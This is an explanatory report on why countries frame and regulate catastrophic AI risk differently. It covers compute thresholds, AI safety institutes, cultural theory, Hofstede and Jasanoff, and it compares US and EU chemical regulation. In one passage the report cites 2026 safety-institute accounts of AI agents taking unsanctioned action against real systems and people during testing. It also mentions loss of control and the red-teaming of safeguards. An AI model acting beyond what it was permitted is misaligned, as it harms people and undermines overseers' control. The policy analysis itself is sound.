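# National risk cultures and the regulation of catastrophic AI risk

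## What does it mean to say that countries see AI risk differently?

Since the early 2020s, governments have written laws, guidelines and strategies for artificial intelligence (AI), but they disagree about which risks to guard against. Most accept that AI already does some harm, such as when hiring software disadvantages certain applicants, chatbots leak personal data or fraudsters clone voices. Some governments also treat the most capable systems as a possible cause of catastrophe, because such a system might help someone make a biological weapon or might escape its operators' control. Scholars of regulation have seen similar disagreements over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and chemicals, where rich countries with access to much the same science made quite different decisions.

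When we say that a country sees AI risk in a certain way, we are describing what its officials, legislators, experts and voters notice and act on. Those people often disagree.

### Two ways of framing the danger

In the catastrophic framing, AI is seen chiefly as a possible cause of mass casualties, loss of human control or human extinction, while in the present-harm framing it is seen chiefly as a cause of harms already occurring, such as discrimination, privacy loss, fraud and job loss. The difference is one of emphasis, since few people who adopt one framing deny the other kind of harm outright.

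California and Colorado have passed laws aimed at different AI risks. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, puts duties on the developers of very large models concerning "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". These categories have no direct counterpart in EU law, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Colorado had by June 2025 enacted a duty of care for companies that build or use automated decision systems, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Such a law is meant to protect people like those whom an algorithm has turned down for a job or a loan. This difference within one country is a reason to be careful with phrases like "the American view".

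Both framings fit on a single scale of severity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts individual and local harms at the bottom, and a public database already documents more than a thousand such incidents. The paper reserves "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and "existential" for those from which humanity never recovers. Policymakers also use "catastrophic" for disasters that affect far less than a tenth of humanity, and the catastrophic framing defined above includes those too.

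The two sides disagree mainly about evidence. People worried about biased hiring can point to rejected applicants, but people worried about extinction have no past case to point to, and once one existed it would be too late to learn from it. Their evidence therefore comes from tests, forecasts and analogies. Grey and Segerie report that some researchers prioritize unlikely but enormous disasters, alongside present harms, because such disasters would be irreversible. The evidence for catastrophic risk has become less hypothetical. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two leading developers published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. Schwab and colleagues cite nineteen such events in ten of the institute's test runs, though these were far from catastrophic.

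Critics often say that warnings of catastrophe crowd out concern for present harm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two findings on the question. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible. Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to stories of existential risk and found that worry about catastrophe rose while worry about current harms did not fall. Individuals can apparently hold both concerns at once, but a government office with a few dozen staff may be unable to attend to both, and the experiment does not show how such warnings affect budgets and agendas.

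### A map of the debate

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) sort the public argument into three camps and read one manifesto-like text from each. They ask of every text what future it describes, whose values and interests count, what science and technology are for, and how much room people have left to change course.

Existential-risk proponents warn that AI more capable than humans could destroy humanity. Oldenburg and Papyshev represent them with *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to build a global "off switch" for developing such systems. Accelerationists think the danger is going too slowly. Their representative text is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen, who holds that markets and technology solve every material problem and that regulators mostly obstruct them. Critical scholars,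 represented by the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), look at surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias. They want affected communities to share in decisions about technology, including the decision not to build something.

Oldenburg and Papyshev find that the texts from all three camps describe a nearly fixed future. MIRI predicts extinction and DAIR predicts deepening inequality unless people adopt their remedies, while Andreessen predicts abundance provided nobody interferes. Oldenburg and Papyshev also see traces of these stories in policy. Britain's institute addresses loss of control alongside nearer concerns such as misuse and bias, a US executive order of January 2025 uses the accelerationist language of a race, and China's planners treat AI as an instrument of development and social stability.

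One text per camp is thin evidence, and MIRI is near the extreme of its camp, since many people take catastrophe seriously without thinking it the default outcome. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that they do not explain how such ideas reach policymakers. The typology is also of limited use for comparing countries because each camp combines a diagnosis with a remedy. Those who fear catastrophe want strict control, while those unconcerned about it want either no regulation (Andreessen) or regulation of something else (DAIR). Nobody in the sample believes the warnings and still prefers light rules, although some governments, including Britain's, take that position.

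### Frontier models, thresholds and institutes

Most policy on catastrophic AI risk concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and developers build other products on it. Bommasani and colleagues' examples of frontier models from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which several generations of models have since overtaken.

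Legislators who want to regulate frontier AI models must define which models count as frontier. They usually set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law's duties apply. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Bommasani and colleagues compare this method with American banking law, which subjects banks with $250 billion or more in assets to closer scrutiny. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", its legal category for large-scale harm from the most capable models. California sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, as did a 2023 US executive order that the federal government has since revoked.

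*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives figures that show which models exceed the European and Californian thresholds. DeepSeek reported using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3, which is below both. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25, and the research group Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. These three models exceed the European threshold but fall short of the Californian one.

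The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough measure of its danger. Pistillo and Villalobos list four ways a developer can get frontier abilities from a model below the training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or spending more computation when the model answers questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example of the last, in which an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. Still, the choice of a threshold reflects how a law frames risk. It attaches duties to a model before anyone has used it, because of what the model might be able to do, whereas laws against present harm mostly attach duties to a use, such as hiring or lending.

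Governments have also created AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and advise ministers, usually without power to regulate. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the first wave, in Britain, the United States and Japan, could neither stop a release nor punish a company, although the British institute won enough trust from developers to test models before release. Its staff check what a model can do, attack its safeguards, and measure how much it adds to what a user could already achieve alone. Access depends on goodwill, and companies can withdraw at any time, leaving the institute without recourse, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Schwab and colleagues examined eleven jurisdictions that have an evaluation body and found only one such body, the European AI Office, with authority to act on its results.

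Critics who focus on present harms object to the narrow mandates of these institutes. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes them as having average budgets of about $10 million and mandates that cover frontier models but not the monitoring of systems already in use. On this account, a new safety institute is evidence that a government has adopted the catastrophic framing, but little evidence of how well it protects people from AI today.

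### Taking a warning seriously and regulating strictly

Receptiveness to catastrophic warnings is how ready a country's officials and public are to treat large-scale disaster from AI as a real possibility and a reason to act. Strictness is how much the law demands of companies and how heavily it penalizes violations. Neither can be inferred from the other, because governments regulate for many reasons. Europe has the most demanding AI law, for example, but this doesn't show that Europeans fear AI catastrophe most. A legislature can impose heavy duties to protect privacy or consumers, and a cabinet alarmed about rogue AI may still prefer research and voluntary testing to legislation.

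Schwab and colleagues offer the best evidence that naming catastrophic risks and having binding rules do not always go together. They read the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, up to 30 July 2026. Among other things, they recorded whether each provision is binding and whether it names loss of control or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Four of the twenty jurisdictions each show a different one of the four possible combinations.

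| | Binding duties on model developers | No binding duties on model developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Official texts name catastrophic risks** | European Union | United Kingdom |
| **Official texts name no catastrophic risks** | South Korea | South Africa |

Britain and South Korea would swap places in a ranking of "concern about AI" depending on whether it measured the risks each country names or the legal force of its rules. British documents name more kinds of risk than those of any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but only in non-binding recommendations, and mainly as risks for the state itself to monitor. South Korea's Framework Act binds developers, but it mentions critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability without naming any catastrophic risk.

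In the EU, the general duty to assess systemic risk is law, but the detailed list of catastrophic risks is in a code of practice that binds only the companies that sign it. South Africa's cell records the absence of a policy document, because the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. We can't tell from that absence whether officials considered the warnings.

The method also favors the EU. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the EU covers their categories best partly because they drew partly on EU law to build them. Legal form can also be misleading. Japan has no binding instrument in the sample, but a Japanese expert told them that companies read ministry guidance as an order. Official texts are at best a proxy for receptiveness, since they show what drafters wrote and not what the public fears.

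### What would count as a risk culture

One explanation for such differences is risk culture, a country's lasting habits of noticing, judging and managing hazards, shared by its public and institutions. The idea goes back to the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. *Risk cultures and dominant approaches towards disasters in seven European countries* (Cornia, Dressel and Pfeil, 2016) turns it into something researchers can look for. The paper compares how people interpret disasters, how far they trust the authorities and whom they blame, and identifies three ideal types: state-oriented, individual-oriented and fatalistic. Each type can be cautious in some ways and bold in others. For example, people who expect the state to protect them may press for strict rules, or may relax because they assume somebody is handling the risk.

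The idea of a national risk culture invites circular reasoning. If the only evidence that a country is cautious about reactors is that it closed them, then "a cautious risk culture" merely redescribes the closure. To explain anything, the culture has to be visible in other behavior. It should persist through changes of government and outlast the alarm caused by any one accident. It should also hold across hazards, so that a country's record on reactors and chemicals predicts its conduct on AI better than chance.

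The second requirement is the hard one to meet. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014) summarises a book-length comparison of European and American regulation, whose contributors found that precaution was "occasional and selective" on both sides and that neither region was more cautious overall. Single examples are poor evidence because an advocate can nearly always find one that suits. Some commentators held that Europeans were more averse to risk, and others that Americans were more precautionary because their regulatory process is more legalistic and adversarial. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) responded to this disagreement with a quantitative comparison. Claims about national attitudes to AI should also be tested quantitatively rather than with single examples.

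Germany is hard to explain by a general national sensitivity to catastrophe. Its public took the possibility of nuclear catastrophe so seriously that the country gave up nuclear power, and a general sensitivity should have led Germans to heed warnings about AI early. Yet Britain, which kept its reactors, opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, while Germany's National Security Council did not decide to found one until 8 June 2026. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the German body is modelled on the British one, has no regulatory role and began as a "virtual" institute drawing on two existing agencies. The council's decision seems to concern mainly cybersecurity. Proposals in the German debate would extend the institute's work to weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but the government has not yet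 settled its mandate.

The gap in dates could exaggerate the difference. EU law on systemic risk applies in Germany, so a German minister had less reason to start from scratch, and the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025. But neither point explains why Germany, so alert to one kind of technological catastrophe, took so long to set up even a small office to look into another.

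## Why would countries regulate the same hazard differently?

Germany's slowness over AI is odd only if a country should be expected to treat different hazards alike, and that depends on why countries differ. Scholars have mostly pointed to five causes: a nation's culture, how its public expects officials to test evidence, its political and legal institutions, the economic interests at stake, and the accidents or scandals it has lived through. The first three change slowly, so if they matter most, a country should regulate reactors, crops and chemicals in recognizably similar ways. Interests and accidents vary from one hazard to another, so if they matter most, a country's record on reactors may be little help in predicting how it will regulate anything else.

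### Culture and the choice of dangers

In *Risk and Culture*, Douglas and Wildavsky (1982) tried to explain why alarm about pollution had spread so quickly through Western countries, especially the United States. They looked for the cause in American society instead of in the hazards, because Americans were living longer than before yet felt more at risk.

Tansey and O'Riordan (1999), in *Cultural theory and risk*, retell an example from Douglas's years of studying taboos. The Hima people of Uganda believed that contact with women made cattle sicken and die. Cattle really do get sick, but this explanation also kept men's and women's roles apart. Douglas thought that industrial societies similarly single out the real dangers they can blame on conduct they already dislike.

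In Douglas and Wildavsky's account of the American case, the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal weakened trust in government. Voluntary groups that distrusted authority and treated their members as equals then grew, including environmental organizations. Such groups have trouble staying together because nobody can give orders and anyone can leave. An outside threat helps unite them, and a bigger threat helps more, so members dwell on small chances of enormous disaster, such as a nuclear accident. This argument is about why people attend to a danger and does not address how large the danger is. Douglas later complained that readers mistook talk of "social construction" for a denial that risks were real.

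The general scheme behind this story has two dimensions. "Group" is how much a person belongs to a bounded unit that shapes their choices. "Grid" is how much outside rules and assigned roles prescribe what a person may do. A military regiment is high on both. The two dimensions combine into four ways of life. *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1996) describes what the scheme predicts people in each will fear and how they will want society to manage risk.

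| Way of life | Group | Grid | Chief fears | Preferred way of managing risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | High | High | Threats to social order, such as crime | Expert committees and universal safety standards |
| Egalitarianism | High | Low | Irreversible global catastrophe, and hazards from secretive, centralized institutions | Public participation in decisions |
| Individualism | Low | Low | Limits on the freedom to bargain, such as business regulation | Cost-benefit analysis |
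| Fatalism | Low | High | No particular danger, since outcomes are a matter of chance | Acceptance of whatever others decide |

Cultural theory describes groups within a society. To explain why two countries regulate differently, it must also claim that, for example, hierarchists have more influence over institutions in one country and individualists have more in the other. Scholars sympathetic to the theory are wary of that step. Tansey and O'Riordan repeat a warning from the anthropological literature that the scheme applies to social settings and cannot distinguish whole societies from one another. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998) note in *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France* that cultural theorists expect all four outlooks to exist within the same nation.

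### What the surveys found

Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, turned the scheme into a questionnaire. He surveyed people in San Francisco and Oakland and scored them by their agreement with statements such as one calling for a "fairness revolution" in the distribution of goods. As Douglas and Wildavsky had predicted, egalitarians tended to worry more about technology and the environment, and hierarchists more about social deviance.

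Later researchers found that these outlooks explain very little. Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, gave Dake's original questions to 141 members of a church organization in Fresno, California. The outlooks accounted for 9.3 percent of the variation between respondents in concern about social problems, and 3.4 percent of the variation in their ratings of specific risks. The scales best explained concern about poverty and racial injustice, although the theory is famous for its account of technological fears. Sjöberg concluded that the theory "simply is wrong". He calculated that correcting for unreliable questions, which supporters had blamed for the weak results, would raise the typical figure in earlier studies only from 5 to 7 percent.

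European results were similar. Brenot and colleagues interviewed 1,022 people in France and found that the outlooks explained at most 6 percent of the variance. In *A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions*, Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1998) could assign only 32 percent of 129 residents of Norwich, England, to a single way of life, while the others showed several at once or none. Marris and colleagues judged the theory less harshly than Sjöberg did, because each outlook still correlated, though very weakly, with concern about the kinds of risk that the theory predicts.

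Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, tried to fix a flaw in Dake's questionnaire. Its separate scales let one person score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, which leaves the theory with no definite prediction about that person's fears. Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* replaces them with two continuous scales, one for grid and one for group, so that each respondent occupies a single point. The new scales are reliable in American samples, but Kahan built them to study conflict among Americans, and he expects the cultural divisions that matter for risk to run within societies. He concedes that his scales have an "American feel" and would probably fail if merely translated. He also sees no reason why hierarchists in England and America should agree about guns, given their countries' different histories. *Comparing cultural theory and cultural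 cognition theory survey measures to each other* (Johnson and Swedlow, 2020) found that neither Kahan's scales nor the older kind were consistently better at predicting whether an outlook would raise or lower people's judgments of risk.

Defenders answer that the surveys tested the wrong thing, because an outlook belongs to an institution and people adopt it while they are there. The anthropologist Steve Rayner wrote that individuals "flit like butterflies" between contexts and change their arguments as they go. Tansey and O'Riordan reject questionnaires that treat the four outlooks as personality types, and Johnson and Swedlow (2021), in *Cultural Theory's Contributions to Risk Analysis*, still present the theory as an institutional approach. Kahan replies that researchers could test the claim by moving people at random between settings and seeing whether their fears changed, but that nobody,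 as far as he knew, had done so. He adds that the opposing camps in *Risk and Culture* were plainly made up of people with lasting convictions.

The surveys leave more uncertainty about national differences than either side suggests. A sample drawn entirely from Norwich cannot show whether Britain differs from France, and a trait that varies little among neighbors might still vary between nations. In the few available comparisons between countries, French respondents had average scores close to those from Sweden, Brazil and Britain on versions of the same questionnaire. Brenot and colleagues suspect that the questions caused this similarity. Either way, the questionnaire has not revealed the national differences that a cultural explanation of regulation requires. If a better questionnaire did find them, and they were unrelated to what countries regulate, the explanation would fail.

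### Hofstede's measure of uncertainty

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede compared nations directly, using more than 100,000 questionnaires from IBM employees in 40 countries. In *National Cultures, Organizational Cultures, and the Role of Management*, Hofstede (2011) recounts that he made little headway comparing individuals, but the data made sense once he compared national averages. One of the resulting dimensions was uncertainty avoidance, or how much stress a society feels about an unknown future. Hofstede holds that such values take generations to change because children absorb them before the age of ten from parents who absorbed them the same way.

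According to a James Madison University teaching handout, *Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions*, Hofstede argues that uncertainty makes people anxious and that societies cope with the anxiety through technology, law and religion. A society that feels this anxiety strongly should want firm, detailed rules. Hofstede reports that countries scoring high on uncertainty avoidance have more laws and put more faith in experts. He also reports that people in these countries drive faster, so the trait seems closer to a dislike of ambiguity than to simple caution, since a familiar danger is not ambiguous. A country could therefore score high and write many rules about a new technology without being especially receptive to warnings of catastrophe.

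Researchers dispute whether uncertainty avoidance exists as a trait outside IBM. *A replication of Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance dimension across nationally representative samples* (2014) used a 2010 survey of 25 European countries and Israel, and its measure correlated at 0.81 with Hofstede's scores in the 17 countries that could be compared. But *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (Minkov and Kaasa, 2021) used data from more than 50,000 respondents in 47 countries and found no such dimension. The questions meant to capture it did not form a consistent measure or match Hofstede's scores, and Minkov and Kaasa call it an artifact of the IBM data. The reversal carries some weight because Minkov wrote the 2014 paper with Hofstede. The dimension may describe differences among European countries and little else, in which case it would not help compare Germany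 with Japan.

### Which claims a public will believe

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studies what it takes to convince people in a given country that a danger is real or a product safe, rather than how fearful the country is. In *Civic Epistemologies*, she uses the title phrase for the "culturally specific ways" in which publics expect the state to produce, test and use knowledge. Her book *Designs on Nature* (2005) developed the idea by comparing biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain and Germany.

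In her account, the American style is contentious. Americans distrust officials' judgment, so they expect rival parties to fight over the evidence in the open, often in court, and they give great weight to explicit numbers. The British style is communitarian. The British trust people who have shown through experience and public service that they can judge on the community's behalf, and they trust plain evidence that anyone could check. Germans seek consensus. They expect a committee representing all the relevant institutions and interests to reason its way to a common position, and they trust the result because the right parties took part.

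The same warning can therefore be received differently in three countries whose populations are equally worried. A lone dissenting scientist can get a hearing in an American courtroom or congressional committee. In Germany the same scientist may achieve little until a recognized body takes up the point, and in Britain much depends on the scientist's personal standing. Jasanoff's account predicts which warnings count and how officials justify their decisions. It is much less definite about how strict the final rule will be, since countries can reach the same rule by different reasoning.

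Like the idea of a national risk culture, this approach can become circular, because researchers infer a country's style from the same controversies that the style is meant to explain. A comparison of three countries also leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Researchers could test the idea more rigorously by showing Germans and Americans the same warning, once as the agreed finding of a representative committee and once as testimony that had survived cross-examination. If the format made no difference, or the same difference in both countries, the result would count against Jasanoff's account. It would also count against her account if a country regularly settled disputes over some hazards through adversarial litigation and others through quiet consensus.

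### Courts, elections and access to the state

Institutional explanations trace these differences to the rules of politics. Political scientist Robert Kagan's *Adversarial Legalism* (2001) describes an American habit of making and enforcing policy through lawyer-led litigation. Americans want government to protect them from harm but do not trust a strong central bureaucracy to do it. Congress therefore writes detailed statutes and lets private parties sue to enforce them. Agencies know that someone will challenge them, so they compile enormous records and write prescriptive rules. Officials in countries that give them more discretion can settle the same matter with companies in private.

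Litigation can make American regulation stricter or looser. Fear of lawsuits makes companies more careful, but companies can also sue to overturn rules. In 1989, after a decade of work, the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not adequately considered less burdensome alternatives. The looser American rules on asbestos after 1991 were therefore not a sign of public indifference.

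Electoral rules affect regulation because they determine how many concerned voters it takes to elect a legislator who shares their concern. In the 1989 European Parliament elections, the British Greens won about 15 percent of the vote but no seats, since each British district elected only the candidate with the most votes. West Germany's more proportional system had put the Greens into the national parliament in 1983 with 5.6 percent. A small party in parliament can bargain over its central issue whenever a larger one needs a coalition partner. Protest movements also need ways to influence the state outside elections, such as licensing hearings and courts, as the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt argued about opponents of nuclear power.

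Comparing several hazards in one country at one time can test whether institutions explain differences in regulation, because the hazards all pass through the same courts and parliament. If a government regulates one chemical strictly and a similar one loosely, its institutions cannot be the whole reason. At most they can explain why a given level of alarm or lobbying has more effect there than elsewhere.

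### Who makes the product and who pays

Interest-based explanations start from the fact that a rule benefits some people and burdens others. A company that makes a hazardous product has a lot to lose from a ban and will organize to prevent it, while the people exposed may each face only a small risk and never organize. Governments of countries with large producers should therefore tend to regulate lightly. If the producers are foreign, a strict rule costs domestic firms little and may win them customers. Governments are also more likely to act when the people who bear the risk get none of the benefit, such as when a town stores waste from generating electricity that others use.

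Moral arguments for a regulation can also conceal private interests. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard illustration in 1983. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained because the laws removed their legal competition. A politician could help the bootleggers while defending the laws on the Baptists' moral grounds.

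The explanation based on economic interests would be weakened if a country imposed strict rules on its own leading exporters over their objections. Its defenders can usually respond by pointing to some other firm that gained, or by arguing that the exporters secretly preferred one strict national rule to many local ones. A fair test therefore requires researchers to write down who stands to gain and lose before they look at the law. Interests also explain laws better than beliefs. A lobby may stop a bill, but it is less clear why the absence of a domestic industry should make ordinary voters afraid of a product.

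### Accidents and lost trust

A trigger event is an accident or scandal that suddenly moves a hazard up the political agenda. In the usual account, officials have assured the public that something is safe, and then it visibly harms people. The public concludes that the officials were careless or dishonest and doubts their other assurances, including those about unrelated products. This gives politicians a reason to act that they previously lacked, and they often adopt whatever proposal is already available.

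The thalidomide disaster shows that harm alone does not determine how quickly a country regulates. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children and did the most damage in West Germany, where its maker was based. The United States had never approved it for sale, yet in 1962 Congress, which was already considering a drug bill, passed a law requiring companies to prove that new medicines were effective as well as safe. West Germany did not adopt a comparable approval system until 1976.

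In Sjöberg's Californian survey, trust in officials accounted for 23 percent of the variance in concern about social problems, far more than cultural outlook did, but only 2.6 percent of the variance in ratings of particular risks. The 23 percent figure is probably inflated, because Sjöberg also asked how well officials were handling each social problem, and people who think crime is out of control will naturally rate the authorities poorly on crime. The survey cannot show whether distrust causes fear or the reverse.

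The explanation would be much weaker if countries that went through the same scandal and lost the same amount of trust still regulated differently afterward. Strict rules that did not follow a scandal would also count against it.

### Where the explanations coincide

Nearly all of these explanations fit the European Community's ban, from 1989, on importing beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which hurt American exporters. A cultural theorist could attribute the ban to European suspicion of tampering with food. Economic interests could also explain it, because Europe had more beef than it could sell. So could a trigger event, since a scandal over hormones in Italian baby food had alarmed consumers around 1980. The ban alone cannot show which of these mattered most.

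Kagan and Jasanoff both expect American agencies to defend their decisions with long records full of numbers, Kagan because judges will review them and Jasanoff because the public distrusts unaided judgment. Decisions that no court can review would help show which explanation is right. If American officials still quantify everything in those cases, Jasanoff's explanation is the better one. The two explanations overlap, however, because Kagan traces the lawsuits to a popular distrust of concentrated power, which is itself a cultural claim. Cultural explanations also overlap with those based on events, since Douglas and Wildavsky's account starts from a war and a scandal that destroyed trust.

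Sometimes two causes appear to work together. Orcos, Perez-Aradros and Blind studied how many firms in 49 countries adopted ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard, between 2000 and 2014. Uncertainty avoidance and the quality of market institutions both helped to explain the differences between countries. However, the study covered firms' choices rather than laws, and the doubts about Hofstede's measure of uncertainty avoidance apply here too.

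The explanations also address different outcomes. Jasanoff's account, the study of trigger events and *Risk and Culture* mainly concern receptiveness to warnings. The institutions Kagan describes and the balance of interests mainly affect strictness, because they shape what happens once people demand action. Hofstede's measure doesn't fit neatly into either group, since people who dislike ambiguity may want detailed rules whether or not they are alarmed.

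Researchers can separate some of these causes by choosing what to compare. Comparing many hazards in one country over a short period holds its culture and institutions nearly constant, so large differences in how it regulates them point to interests, events or the hazards themselves. Comparing many countries after one widely reported accident holds the event constant and reveals how the countries already differed. Both methods need records on many hazards, not just the famous ones.

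## Is Europe really more cautious than the United States?

The fullest records of that kind compare the United States with Europe. Many people assume Europe is more cautious. In 1999 Pascal Lamy, the EU's trade commissioner, said that Americans allow a product if nobody has proved it risky, while Europeans refuse it if there is a chance of risk. If that held for hazards in general, Europe's strict AI law would need no special explanation. Chemicals are a fair test of this view because its supporters cite them as their clearest case and scholars have compared the two sides' chemical rules since the early 1980s.

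### Different procedures, similar strictness

In *Controlling Chemicals* (1985), Ronald Brickman, Sheila Jasanoff and Thomas Ilgen compared how the United States, Britain, France and West Germany regulated toxic chemicals. Wiener (2003), in *Whose Precaution After All?*, counts it among several studies from the 1980s that found American and European regulation used different procedures but was about equally strict.

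Brickman's *Science and the Politics of Toxic Chemical Regulation* likewise links the long technical records of American agencies to the constant threat of challenge. In Europe, a ministry usually sent the file to a standing committee of scientists, companies and unions, whose members bargained until they agreed. The committee could license a pesticide or food additive within months, using the manufacturer's data, while an American rule normally took years. Brickman thought the American system produced more knowledge. The European system kept disputes calmer, but the public could not tell how much of a decision rested on science rather than bargaining.

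The finding of similar strictness averages over many chemicals. Jasanoff's *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality* reports that the four-country study also found that European governments gave carcinogens lower priority and did less testing than the American government. Judged on cancer alone, the United States would have seemed more cautious than Europe in 1985.

### Who has to prove what

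The main American law on industrial chemicals is the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress passed in 1976 and rewrote in 2016. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces it. The EU's counterpart is a 2006 regulation called REACH, short for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals.

| | TSCA, 1976 | TSCA since 2016 | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must produce evidence** | The EPA, which could order tests only after finding a possible risk or large-scale use | The EPA, which can order tests without that finding | The company, before it sells a tonne or more a year |
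| **Data on a new chemical** | Whatever the company already had | The same, but the EPA must reach a safety finding before sale | A fixed list of tests that grows with tonnage |
| **Chemicals already on sale** | Stayed on sale unless the EPA acted | The EPA must evaluate them in order of priority | Companies had to register them by 2018 or stop selling |
| **Grounds for a ban** | Unreasonable risk, weighed against cost, with the least burdensome remedy | Unreasonable risk, judged without regard to cost | Unacceptable risk, which the authorities must show |

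The 1976 law required the EPA to have evidence of danger before it could demand the tests that would supply that evidence. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market, and the EPA restricted only a handful of them in forty years. A court ruling that threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban discouraged the agency from trying again.

European law had much the same gap until REACH. From 1981 companies had to test new chemicals before selling them, but about 100,000 older ones needed no tests, and those made up more than 99 percent of the volume on the market. This gave companies a reason to keep using old, untested substances. REACH covers both old and new chemicals, under the slogan "no data, no market", and requires more tests at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Tonnage is a proxy for how many people a chemical is likely to reach, much as a compute threshold is for what an AI model can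 do.

Even so, REACH only partly reverses the burden of proof. Companies must supply the data, but authorities who want to restrict a substance still have to make the case against it. The burden shifts fully to companies for about 60 substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer or build up in the body. A company that wants to keep using one must show that it can control the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. German government scientists reported in 2018 that about a third of the company files they checked on the highest-volume chemicals fell short of the legal requirements.

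The two laws have moved somewhat closer since 2016. In 2024 the EPA used its new powers to ban the last form of asbestos still imported into the United States and to restrict several common solvents. In September 2025, under a new administration, it proposed to judge each use of a chemical separately instead of the chemical as a whole, which would make it easier to leave some uses unregulated. The European Commission promised a tougher REACH in 2020, then repeatedly postponed its proposal and missed its target of late 2025.

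### One solvent under both systems

Dichloromethane, which Americans call methylene chloride, is a solvent that strips paint well. Its vapor can kill a person working in a closed bathroom, and it probably causes cancer.

The EU decided in 2009 to ban methylene chloride from paint strippers. Sales to the public ended by December 2011, and most professional use ended the following year. The EU made the decision under an older directive, and the restriction became part of REACH. In the United States, the EPA proposed a similar ban in January 2017, after Congress had strengthened TSCA. Relatives of men who had died using the strippers campaigned for a ban, and the EPA issued a final rule in 2019, but it covered only consumers. A further rule in 2024 prohibited most industrial and commercial uses. American consumers got this protection about eight years after Europeans did.

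The United States acted first on other uses of the solvent. American regulators banned it from cosmetics in 1989, when European law allowed them to contain up to 35 percent. In 1997 the United States cut the limit on workers' average exposure over a shift to 25 parts per million. Twenty years later the EU adopted a guideline value of 100 parts per million, which member states use to set their own limits. The EPA's 2024 rule lowered the American limit to 2 parts per million for workplaces that may still use the solvent.

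For this chemical, Europe looks more careful when the comparison is based on paint stripper, and the United States does when it is based on workplace air. Anyone who wants a single verdict has to decide which use matters most.

### Copies in Asia

South Korea passed its own chemical registration law, known as K-REACH, in 2013, and it took effect in 2015. Two events helped build support for it. In 2011 the authorities linked fatal lung disease to disinfectants that families added to their humidifiers, and in 2012 a hydrofluoric acid leak killed workers in the city of Gumi. The law at first covered new chemicals and a selected list of existing ones. A later amendment extended it to all existing chemicals sold in quantities of a tonne or more, with deadlines running to 2030. In 2025 the government eased the rule for new chemicals, raising the amount that triggers full registration from 100 kilograms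 to a tonne.

Other Asian governments borrowed less from REACH. Taiwan added registration to its toxic chemicals law in 2013. China's 2010 rules, nicknamed "China REACH" by the trade press, demand more data as tonnage rises but apply only to new substances, so they omit the most important part of REACH, its coverage of existing substances. Japan began requiring review of new chemicals before sale in 1973, decades before REACH, after cooking oil contaminated with industrial chemicals poisoned many people. A 2009 amendment made companies report how much they sell of older substances and let the government choose which to assess, an approach closer to the American law of 2016 than to REACH.

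The political scientist David Vogel gives a commercial reason for such copying in an article for the LSE. He argues that global firms design for Europe because a product that meets European standards can be sold anywhere. A Korean exporter that already has to compile a file for the European agency has little extra work if Seoul requires a similar one. Korea also had its own scandal, so it is hard to tell how much of its law came from copying and how much from the scandal. Copying is another reason not to assume that a country with a strict law is alarmed about the risk, and the same problem arises as other countries copy the EU's AI Act.

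### What the precautionary principle allows

Under its first article, REACH is based on the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against a serious hazard. It grew out of *Vorsorge* (foresight), a German legal idea of the early 1970s. The EU's treaties now make the precautionary principle a basis of environmental policy.

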